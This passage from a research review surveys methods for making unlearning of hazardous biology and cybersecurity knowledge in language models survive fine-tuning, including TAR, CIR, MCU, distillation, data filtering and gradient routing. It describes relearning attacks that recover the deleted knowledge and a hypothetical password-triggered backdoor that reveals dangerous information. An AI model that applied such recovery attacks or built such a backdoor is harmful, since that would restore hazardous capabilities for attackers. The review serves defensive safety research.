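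The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger had to drop the skill questions from WMDP. They acknowledge that they could not divide an ability such as programming into T and V. The test therefore works best for isolated facts and largely cannot be applied to the abilities that worry developers most. Roger thinks that removing the facts behind a skill, such as the syntax of Python, could remove the skill too, but the experiments did not test this.

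Methods that make a model resist fine-tuning also complicate the test, because it relies on fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by one such method, RepNoise. After an extensive search for suitable training settings, they recovered as much knowledge as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

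Another comment under the essay describes what could happen if someone found a reliable way to block fine-tuning. A developer could then train a model to give dangerous information only to people who enter a password. Nobody without the password could extract it, even with full access to the weights, and the information would count as removed under Deeb and Roger's test.

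## Making deletion after training permanent: tamper resistance, selective updates and distillation

Training on just ten harmless texts restored the biology knowledge that RMU had hidden, so deleting knowledge from a model with public weights achieves little unless the deletion survives further training.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated the attacker during unlearning. Ordinary unlearning makes a model do badly on hazardous text now. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), tries to make it do badly even after someone has fine-tuned it:

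1. The developer applies an ordinary form of unlearning. Like RMU, it pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random values.
2. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. The program tests the copy on hazardous text and calculates which change to its weights would make it do worse.
4. It applies that change to the original model, along with a change that protects performance on harmless text. Then it discards the copy and starts again from step 2, 750 times in all.

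The program is minimising

λ_TR · (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the model still handles harmless text well. Step 4 is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace the influence of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack.

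TAR's results depended on the definition of "badly". When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded wrong predictions, TAR disrupted only the first few steps of the attacker's fine-tuning before the attacker quickly recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty, meaning probabilities spread evenly over the possible next words, TAR eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

They then attacked the biology version of the model in 26 ways, using 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The figures are percentages of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where guessing would give 25%.

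| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR held up about as well for chemistry and cybersecurity, but it lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects, whereas RMU lowered it by between one and two.

### Five more tries

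Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of these attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Tamirisa and colleagues' reported results fell within the range of the new ones, but for all three attacks the best of the five runs scored over 60% on hazardous biology, close to the model's score before unlearning. An attacker could also run the attack five times and keep the best model.

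Fine-tuning often begins with very small weight updates that gradually get larger. One of the original attacks increased them over the first 30 training steps. Qi and colleagues extended this increase to 100 steps and shrank the updates again afterwards, and the attack then succeeded consistently. The reason seems to be that small early updates avoid the enormous weight changes the TAR model otherwise produces at the start of fine-tuning, which probably wreck it before it can relearn anything.

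If that is right, TAR obstructs fine-tuning but doesn't remove the knowledge. Two other results support this. Fine-tuning on the retain set, biology text that the model was supposed to keep, also restored most of the score on hazardous questions. And an earlier release of the TAR model could answer many hazardous questions without further training. It scored no better than guessing in the usual test format, but got more than 45% right when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the written replies. A later release fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

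Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. The number of attacks had grown to 28 in the version they examined, and 20 of those were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. Attackers can look for the method that works, so the average is less informative than it would be if they picked one at random. Qi and colleagues suggest following the makers of safes, who state what a safe withstands. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that an expert with common burglary tools failed to open the safe in 15 minutes.

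### Removing what France shares with Spain

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think further training undoes unlearning so easily because most unlearning damages the wrong things. A model can stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, because it has lost the meaning of "capital", or because it no longer expects an answer after "is". The weight changes that made a small Llama model unlearn France's capital also made it unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Training the model on other capitals then repairs the general damage, which also restores its ability to answer "Paris".

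An invented example with two numbers shows how this works. Suppose the first number in a layer's activations stands for "question about a capital" and the second for "France". The sentence about France produces (2, 1) and the one about Spain (2, 0). An unlearning step changes the layer's weights in proportion to the activations, so unlearning Paris subtracts (2, 1) from them. Each answer then weakens by the product of this change and the sentence's own activations:

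France: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

Spain: 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4

Now someone fine-tunes the model on the sentence about Spain until "Madrid" is back at full strength. That adds (2, 0) to the weights, which also restores 4 of the 5 points France had lost, although the training text never mentioned France.

The developer can prevent this by setting the first number in the update to zero, so that each step subtracts only (0, 1). Five such steps weaken France by 5 and leave Spain unchanged. Training on Spain then has no damage to repair, so "Paris" stays weak.

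Real activations consist of thousands of numbers without labels. Sondej and Yang assume that a direction is general if it is common to many of the texts. Their method, CIR, works like this:

1. A program runs the model on the forget set. For each feed-forward layer, it records the incoming activations and the gradients, which indicate how the layer's output would have to change to make the model forget.
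2. It calculates the average of each, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most.
3. It removes the average and the top 24 directions from the activations, and the average and the top 36 from the gradients. It removes each direction with the formula that Shone and Dunlap used to cancel a single one.
4. It computes the weight changes from what is left and applies them. After each pass through the forget set, it determines the directions again.

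Sondej and Yang stop unlearning when the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. In 50 trial runs, fine-tuning could undo forgetting that happened after this point but not earlier forgetting. They found the threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models. It could still explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed up to 5% damage, recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy when they tested older methods.

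CIR has a more modest aim than TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted TAR to stop an attacker from using hazardous papers to reteach the model what was deleted. Sondej and Yang evaluate CIR with Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on 80% of the deleted facts and checks whether it can recall the rest. They therefore only try to ensure that a deleted fact does not return unless someone supplies it.

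### The minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how much of the unlearning comes undone in each direction. They call the directions in which activations vary most the dominant components, and the remaining ones the minor components. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. With a simplified model of training, they derive

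recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in a direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If an attacker has trained long enough to recover 90% in one direction, the formula gives only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating a score for how well the model has forgotten, so changing those components barely improves the score. CIR filters the weight changes instead, and a developer can use both. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after up to 100 passes through the retraining facts. The CIR rows use a training objective that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimization, is an existing technique for finding weights where small changes make little difference.

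| Method | General knowledge (biology run) | Biology: forgotten → relearned | Cybersecurity: forgotten → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.0 (original) | 57.6 (original) |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| CIR + SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.2 → 28.5 |

These scores are the average probability the model gives to the right answer, so they are not directly comparable with the scores in the other tables. After relearning, the RMU model had 91% of the original's cybersecurity knowledge, counting only points above guessing, compared with 37% for CIR, 20% for CIR with MCU, and 11% for CIR with SAM. In biology, CIR left 12% recoverable and CIR with MCU about 4%. All three versions of CIR also did far less damage to general knowledge than RMU did.

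The ranking among those three is uncertain. The test had at most about 29 biology questions and 41 cybersecurity questions, so one biology question is worth more than three points, as much as the gap between CIR with and without MCU. But adding MCU lowered the relearned scores in both subjects on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so luck is a less likely explanation. Some of the knowledge that seems recoverable may also be test-taking skill. Sondej and Yang found that for cybersecurity questions where retraining raised the score, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the others.

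Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. CIR with MCU stayed at about 28% in both subjects. An attacker who had the original model would not need to do this, but it is a useful check that the method resists more than one kind of fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues did not test clever prompts or compression, which had recovered knowledge from models unlearned with older methods.

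CIR takes less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor, which would be fast enough for an emergency. Writing down the facts takes much longer. Sondej and Yang used 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, with three short sentences for each, and they estimate that real protection would require orders of magnitude more. Experts would have to write these sentences, and publishing them would help attackers. The developer might also have to repeat the work in other languages, since unlearning a sentence about Paris in English had only 16% as strong an effect in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

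CIR is also unsuited, in its present form, to deleting a tendency such as deceptiveness. A tendency may show up in many kinds of text, and CIR would then filter out the directions that have to change to remove it.

### Blocking the shortcut

A different explanation for fragile unlearning is that training recruits weights that had nothing to do with the knowledge and uses them to suppress it. Shone and Dunlap saw something like this in models where certain neurons had become many times as active as before. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tried to rule it out with a method called FDCU. For each weight, a program calculates

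contribution = weight × (rate at which the answer's log probability rises with that weight)

If the contribution is positive, the weight helps to produce the unwanted answer and the program may change it. If it is zero or negative, the program divides the change by 1 + β. With β set to 20, about 5% of the change is still applied, so the formula limits suppression but does not prevent it entirely. A second factor protects weights that matter for general knowledge.

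On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FDCU's score on hazardous biology rose from 31.9% after unlearning to 32.5% after retraining, and its cybersecurity score rose from 27.3% to 27.4%. CIR did almost as well in biology (33.4% after retraining) and slightly better in cybersecurity (27.1%). But this retraining was much lighter than the retraining Xiao and colleagues used. It made three passes through a fifth of the forget set and trained only small adapters, so the low scores are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could recover.

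The best evidence for the explanation comes from a related experiment, in which FDCU taught a model with three billion weights to withhold harmful answers. The model initially refused 91.0% of the time when trained with the rule against recruiting other weights, and 90.5% without it. After retraining, those rates fell to 88.6% and 81.2%.

None of the models in these tests of CIR, MCU and FDCU had more than about nine billion weights.

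### Copying the answers into a new network

All of these methods start from weights that contain the knowledge, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much of a handicap that is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were practically the same as those of the English-only model. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly, but when both models were then trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

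They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's predictions. This technique is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The third network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned one as the teacher:

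1. The developer applies unlearning to the original model, which only has to suppress the unwanted knowledge.
2. The developer creates a new network with random weights.
3. Both networks read a large amount of unsorted text, and the new network learns to give the same probabilities for the next word as the teacher.

The unsorted text can include Korean. The new network learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions rather than to predict the actual next word, and the teacher no longer makes useful predictions about Korean. Any knowledge of Korean left in the teacher's weights has no effect on its outputs, so training does not pass it on. Kodama and colleagues saw the same in their tiny networks, where distillation was the only method that replaced the stored pattern.

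Some knowledge can still pass to the student through the teacher's outputs, so the result depends on how well they suppress it. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to make a model keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain about the forget set, reached 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU teacher improved its resistance to relearning, but the results were weaker.

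Lee and colleagues used a demanding relearning test, training each model for 500 steps on the forget set at several learning rates and counting the attacker's best result. This training teaches the material again, but they could compare the results with those of a model that had never learned it. In some cases the distilled models relearned the material almost as slowly as that model learned it. Matching that model is the most that distillation can achieve, since a network that has never seen Korean can still learn it from Korean text.

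### The price of a fresh start

Training a new network from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried erasing the old one only partly, in a method they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The new network starts from

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the weights stay as they are. The closer α gets to 1, the less of them is left. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, plus 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then repairs the damaged network by training it to match the unlearned model's outputs. More damage makes the deletion harder to reverse but takes longer to repair.

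At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted relearning as well as those retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it still took 60–80% as much computation as retraining. If the same ratio held for Llama-2-7b, UNDO would need at least 110,000 GPU-hours, whereas Eldan and Russinovich used about one GPU-hour for their Harry Potter experiment. Unless the developer took the old model offline, it would remain in use with its dangerous knowledge until UNDO finished.

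The saving in labelled data is much larger. Filtering requires labels for the entire training text, but UNDO needed them for only 0.01% of it, because the unlearned model's predictions replace the unwanted text wherever it appears. This only works if unlearning on a small sample also suppresses the knowledge contained in unlabelled documents. It did for Korean, which is easy to tell apart from English. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions, where hazardous and ordinary biology are much harder to separate.

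If a developer already plans to distill a model, applying unlearning first adds little to the cost. But the original model still contains the information that was removed, so the developer has to delete that model or guard it.

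## Leaving the knowledge out of training: the Deep Ignorance models

Models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as models that had never seen the material. Models that never saw the material are the standard for judging erasure because they contain none of the knowledge, hidden or otherwise. A developer can also make such a model directly by filtering the relevant documents out before training.

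Filtering cannot remove knowledge from a trained model, so the developer has to decide before training which subjects are dangerous. If a danger comes to light afterwards, the developer can only filter the data and train a new model, and the old one keeps the dangerous knowledge. A faulty filter causes the same problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the fault may show only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer may then have to start again.

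### Filtering 410 million documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering on dual-use biology. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers used a filter with two stages:

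1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model had collected these from papers on hazardous biology, and the researchers kept only terms for which such papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to concern a hazardous subject. The threshold is very cautious, and a document goes if any passage scores above about 1%.

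The strong filter removes every document that the word search catches, without using the second-stage classifier. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. All the models still trained on the same number of tokens.

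Running both filtering stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Training took about 15,600 GPU-hours per model, and a developer who discovers a problem later has to repeat all of it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, after finding that many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three other language models all answered the same 405 correctly without seeing the question. Some of the WMDP scores in earlier experiments therefore probably overstate what the models knew. The researchers dropped the 405 questions from their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it gave each answer's wording.

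The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as reported in the longer 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance*. Random guessing would score 25% on each of the two biology tests. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
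| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The model trained with the strong filter did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but on multiple choice it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may be test-taking skill, and some may be knowledge from documents that the filter missed. The unfiltered model had little of the tested knowledge to begin with, because the researchers stopped training once it got half of the original WMDP questions right.

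The filters did little harm to the models' general ability or their knowledge of high-school and college biology, but the researchers left virology out of the biology test because it overlaps too much with WMDP. The models' losses in virology could be considerable. In a check on labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents caught by the word search were about hazardous biology. The search list contains terms such as "coronaviruses" and "memory B cells", which also appear in much ordinary medical writing.

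### Teaching the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the ignorance would last by fine-tuning the filtered models on WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They did the same to models protected with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does. They estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods.

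Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text is more revealing, since it can't teach a model virology. It quickly undid circuit breaking, much as ten harmless examples undid RMU, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking only hides the knowledge and the filtered models never had it.

The comparison did not include CIR or MCU, so filtering's lead over the best current methods may be smaller than it suggests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think obtaining good training data would be harder, and cite what WMDP cost to make. But that cost included paying experts to write test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the fine-tuning data consisted of published papers.

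A second experiment, in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They tried to keep medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, either by removing whole documents or by removing only the medical words and phrases. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. This took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many after removing individual tokens. The test is stricter than O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions because the attacker has to catch up completely, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

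Removing tokens also worked better than removing whole documents when the models had not been attacked. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The fraction was about 1/30 for document filtering. A news article about farming may contain one sentence on a disease, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article.

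O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the filtered data, an idea similar to Roger's proposal to fill a model with fake software vulnerabilities. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess.

### When the answer is in the prompt

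A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact appears in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Even deleting the knowledge perfectly from a model's weights would have the same limit, which matters most for agents that can look things up.

Filtering does not stop a model from using an abstract pasted into its prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely solved this problem, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The combination also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, but it has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning.

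However, an attacker can exploit both weaknesses in turn. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed. They note that a model may add little here, since somebody who can find the right paper can also read it. That is fair for single facts, but a capable model could still help by explaining and connecting several papers. The model's ability to use supplied papers can even be useful if it runs only on a company's servers, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a collection of hazardous papers and withhold it from everyone else.

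Filtering can also be combined with refusal training. Barez and colleagues worried that a model without dangerous knowledge would be bad at recognising dangerous requests, but Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. Even the token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse questions about infectious diseases and answer those about neurology.

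### What slips past the filter

The word search in Deep Ignorance missed 2% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test. If the training data contained a million such documents, 20,000 would get through at that rate. These might well repeat the same facts in different wordings, which is how Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned best. The search could miss a larger share in real training data, since most of the labelled examples were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the internet is more varied.

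Rathi and Radford measured the effect of bad labels by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge too.

A filter's quality is also hard to know in advance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). When they added the best-scoring classifier as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

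Leaks may be more serious in larger models because these learn more from each example, but this is still a conjecture. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. They suggest that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### What a model can work out for itself

Even a perfect filter would let through two harmless facts, A and B, that together imply a dangerous fact, C. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has rightly approved. They cite experiments in which language models drew general conclusions from scattered hints in their training data.

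The closest evidence from biology concerns Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained simple predictors on the model's internal activity. These estimated some properties of the missing viruses about as well as predictors built on a model that had seen them. Part of the information came from the labelled examples used to train the predictors, but Evo 2 had evidently learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses. Fine-tuning also quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, especially about close relatives of the viruses in the fine-tuning data.

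This does not show that a language model can work out a missing fact about weapons, and the Deep Ignorance models were unlikely to show it because they were small and had to answer without reasoning through the problem first. The claim that capable models could do so rests mostly on the argument that people discovered all of this knowledge without being told it, so a model that reasons well enough could presumably do the same. How soon that makes filtering useless is unknown, and it probably depends on whether the missing knowledge follows from theory or had to come from laboratory experiments.

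Tendencies seem to be harder to filter out than facts. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas being rude or complying with a bad request requires no special knowledge.

### What developers have done

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related content and cut several biology datasets by about half. The company then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets, and found no clear difference in biology. This is weak evidence against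 filtering in general, because a model can learn a subject quite well from half the documents about it.

Filtering had a modest effect in an experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Their best filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without significant losses in ordinary science, code or prose. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a commercial model.

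In 2026 a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its main defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had little effect, and removing enough to make a real difference would probably have meant cutting so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The company also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. It preferred classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. The post gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how good the filters were. Anthropic's position doesn't apply to models with public weights, because anyone who runs such a model can switch the classifiers off.

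Other companies say little about whether they filter their training data. Casper and colleagues note that the documents developers publish about their models often omit how much data they filtered. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly do such filtering, "and who knows if they do it".

Cost is another obstacle for a company that wants to serve both the public and virologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Rathi and Radford think a developer could make the expert version by training the filtered model further on the missing data, which should cost much less than training a second model from scratch. Anthropic has been experimenting with another approach, in which a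 single model stores its dual-use knowledge in separate parts that the company can delete.

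## Knowledge stored in parts that can be deleted: gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM

A developer can train a single model and store what it learns about virology in a marked part of the network. Virologists can use the full model, and deleting the marked part produces the public version, so the developer doesn't need to train two models.

This also avoids searching the finished weights for the knowledge. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that models often use their general abilities to memorise text, which makes it impractical to remove the text afterwards without damaging those abilities.

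### One training step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, described a way to control where a network stores what it learns. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which indicates how the prediction error would change if the weight changed. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a number called a mask, which depends on the text:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

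A weight with a mask of 1 learns as usual, and a weight with a mask of 0 stays the same. The mask only affects learning, so the model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

Suppose a network has a general part and a removable part, each with one weight, and its prediction is the sum of the two weights. The weights are 0.2 and 0.1, so the prediction is 0.3, but the correct prediction for a sentence about a virus is 1. Training minimises half the squared error, so the gradient is −0.7 for both weights. With a step size of 0.5, a weight with a mask of 1 rises by 0.35.

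| | General part | Removable part | Prediction | Prediction after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| After a routed step (masks 0 and 1) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Deleting the removable part after the ordinary step leaves half of what the network learned. The routed step changes only the weight in the removable part, so the network learns more slowly, but deletion then leaves the general part as it was before the network saw the sentence.

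After two more routed steps, the prediction is 0.91. Suppose the next sentence is about the same virus but has no label, so both weights learn from it. Each rises by only 0.04, because little error is left to correct. If the unlabelled sentence had come first, the general weight would have risen by 0.35.

Once part of a network has specialised in a subject, it also helps to predict related text that nobody has labelled, so the other parts learn less from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If absorption works in real models, routing has an advantage over filtering, because every document a filter misses trains the whole model.

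### Forests and viruses

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The researchers added neurons to some of the layers, routed what the model learned from these stories into the new neurons, and deleted them after training. A little fine-tuning on the other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

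When some of the forest stories had no label, the routed model forgot more than a model trained on filtered data. It also got worse at the other stories, and this damage grew as the researchers routed more text. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing did only about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage.

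They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words and word parts, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on WMDP's hazardous biology papers. But it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94, so the neurons had evidently stored much more than virology.

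Brief fine-tuning on two of the biology papers repaired most of this damage. The loss stayed slightly above its original level, by 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. The biology figure hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

### SGTM: masking the weights directly

Cloud and colleagues masked the signal that travels backwards through the network during training. Blocking this signal at one layer also changes what earlier layers learn, and some of the general weights can still learn from the forget set. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a variant called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It calculates all the gradients as usual and only then sets those of the general weights to zero.

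SGTM also trains the general part to work alone, by switching the removable part off for some of the ordinary text:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | both | removable part |
| Labelled as retain set | general part | general part |
| Unlabelled | both | both |

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. To imitate a faulty classifier, they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

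Filtering removed Spanish slightly better than SGTM when the labels were perfect. SGTM removed it better when any share of the Spanish text was unlabelled, though the model's English was somewhat worse. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the general part was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. Shilov and colleagues call this percentage leakage, and it is 100% for a filter by definition.

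Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging because larger models may learn more from each document a filter misses. But the missing labels were random, and English and Spanish are easy to tell apart. The calculation may also understate leakage, because a model can give Spanish words extremely low probabilities after the deletion even if it retains some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not here.

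They also measured how strongly unlabelled text changed each part of the network, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly changed the removable part and English text mainly changed the general part, as absorption would predict.

### Biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used real classification errors. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article to a topic, so an article classified under medicine or farming could still contain a lot of biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

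The table shows what percentage of an unfiltered model's training computation would have been enough to reach the same performance.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4–5 | 33 | 115 |
| SGTM | 1 | 62 | 95 |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on other topics because filtering left more training time for those topics. SGTM removed the most biology. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but much less than the weak filter, a loss that a medical company might find hard to accept.

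Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. After RMU, this took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology. After SGTM, it took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, seven times as much. The model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps, and the one trained on weakly filtered data took 325.

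The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker would need roughly two-thirds of that amount to restore what SGTM had removed, compared with a tenth for RMU. SGTM's small advantage over the weak filter is less certain, because part of it seems to come from SGTM's model being slightly worse in general, which also slows its relearning.

Before the deletion, trusted users could be given the full model, but on biology it performed only as well as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. It learned little from the biology articles because they could change only a tiny part of the network. Letting the articles also change some of the shared weights made the full model much better at biology, and deletion still removed most of its biology knowledge.

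### GRAM: one module for each subject

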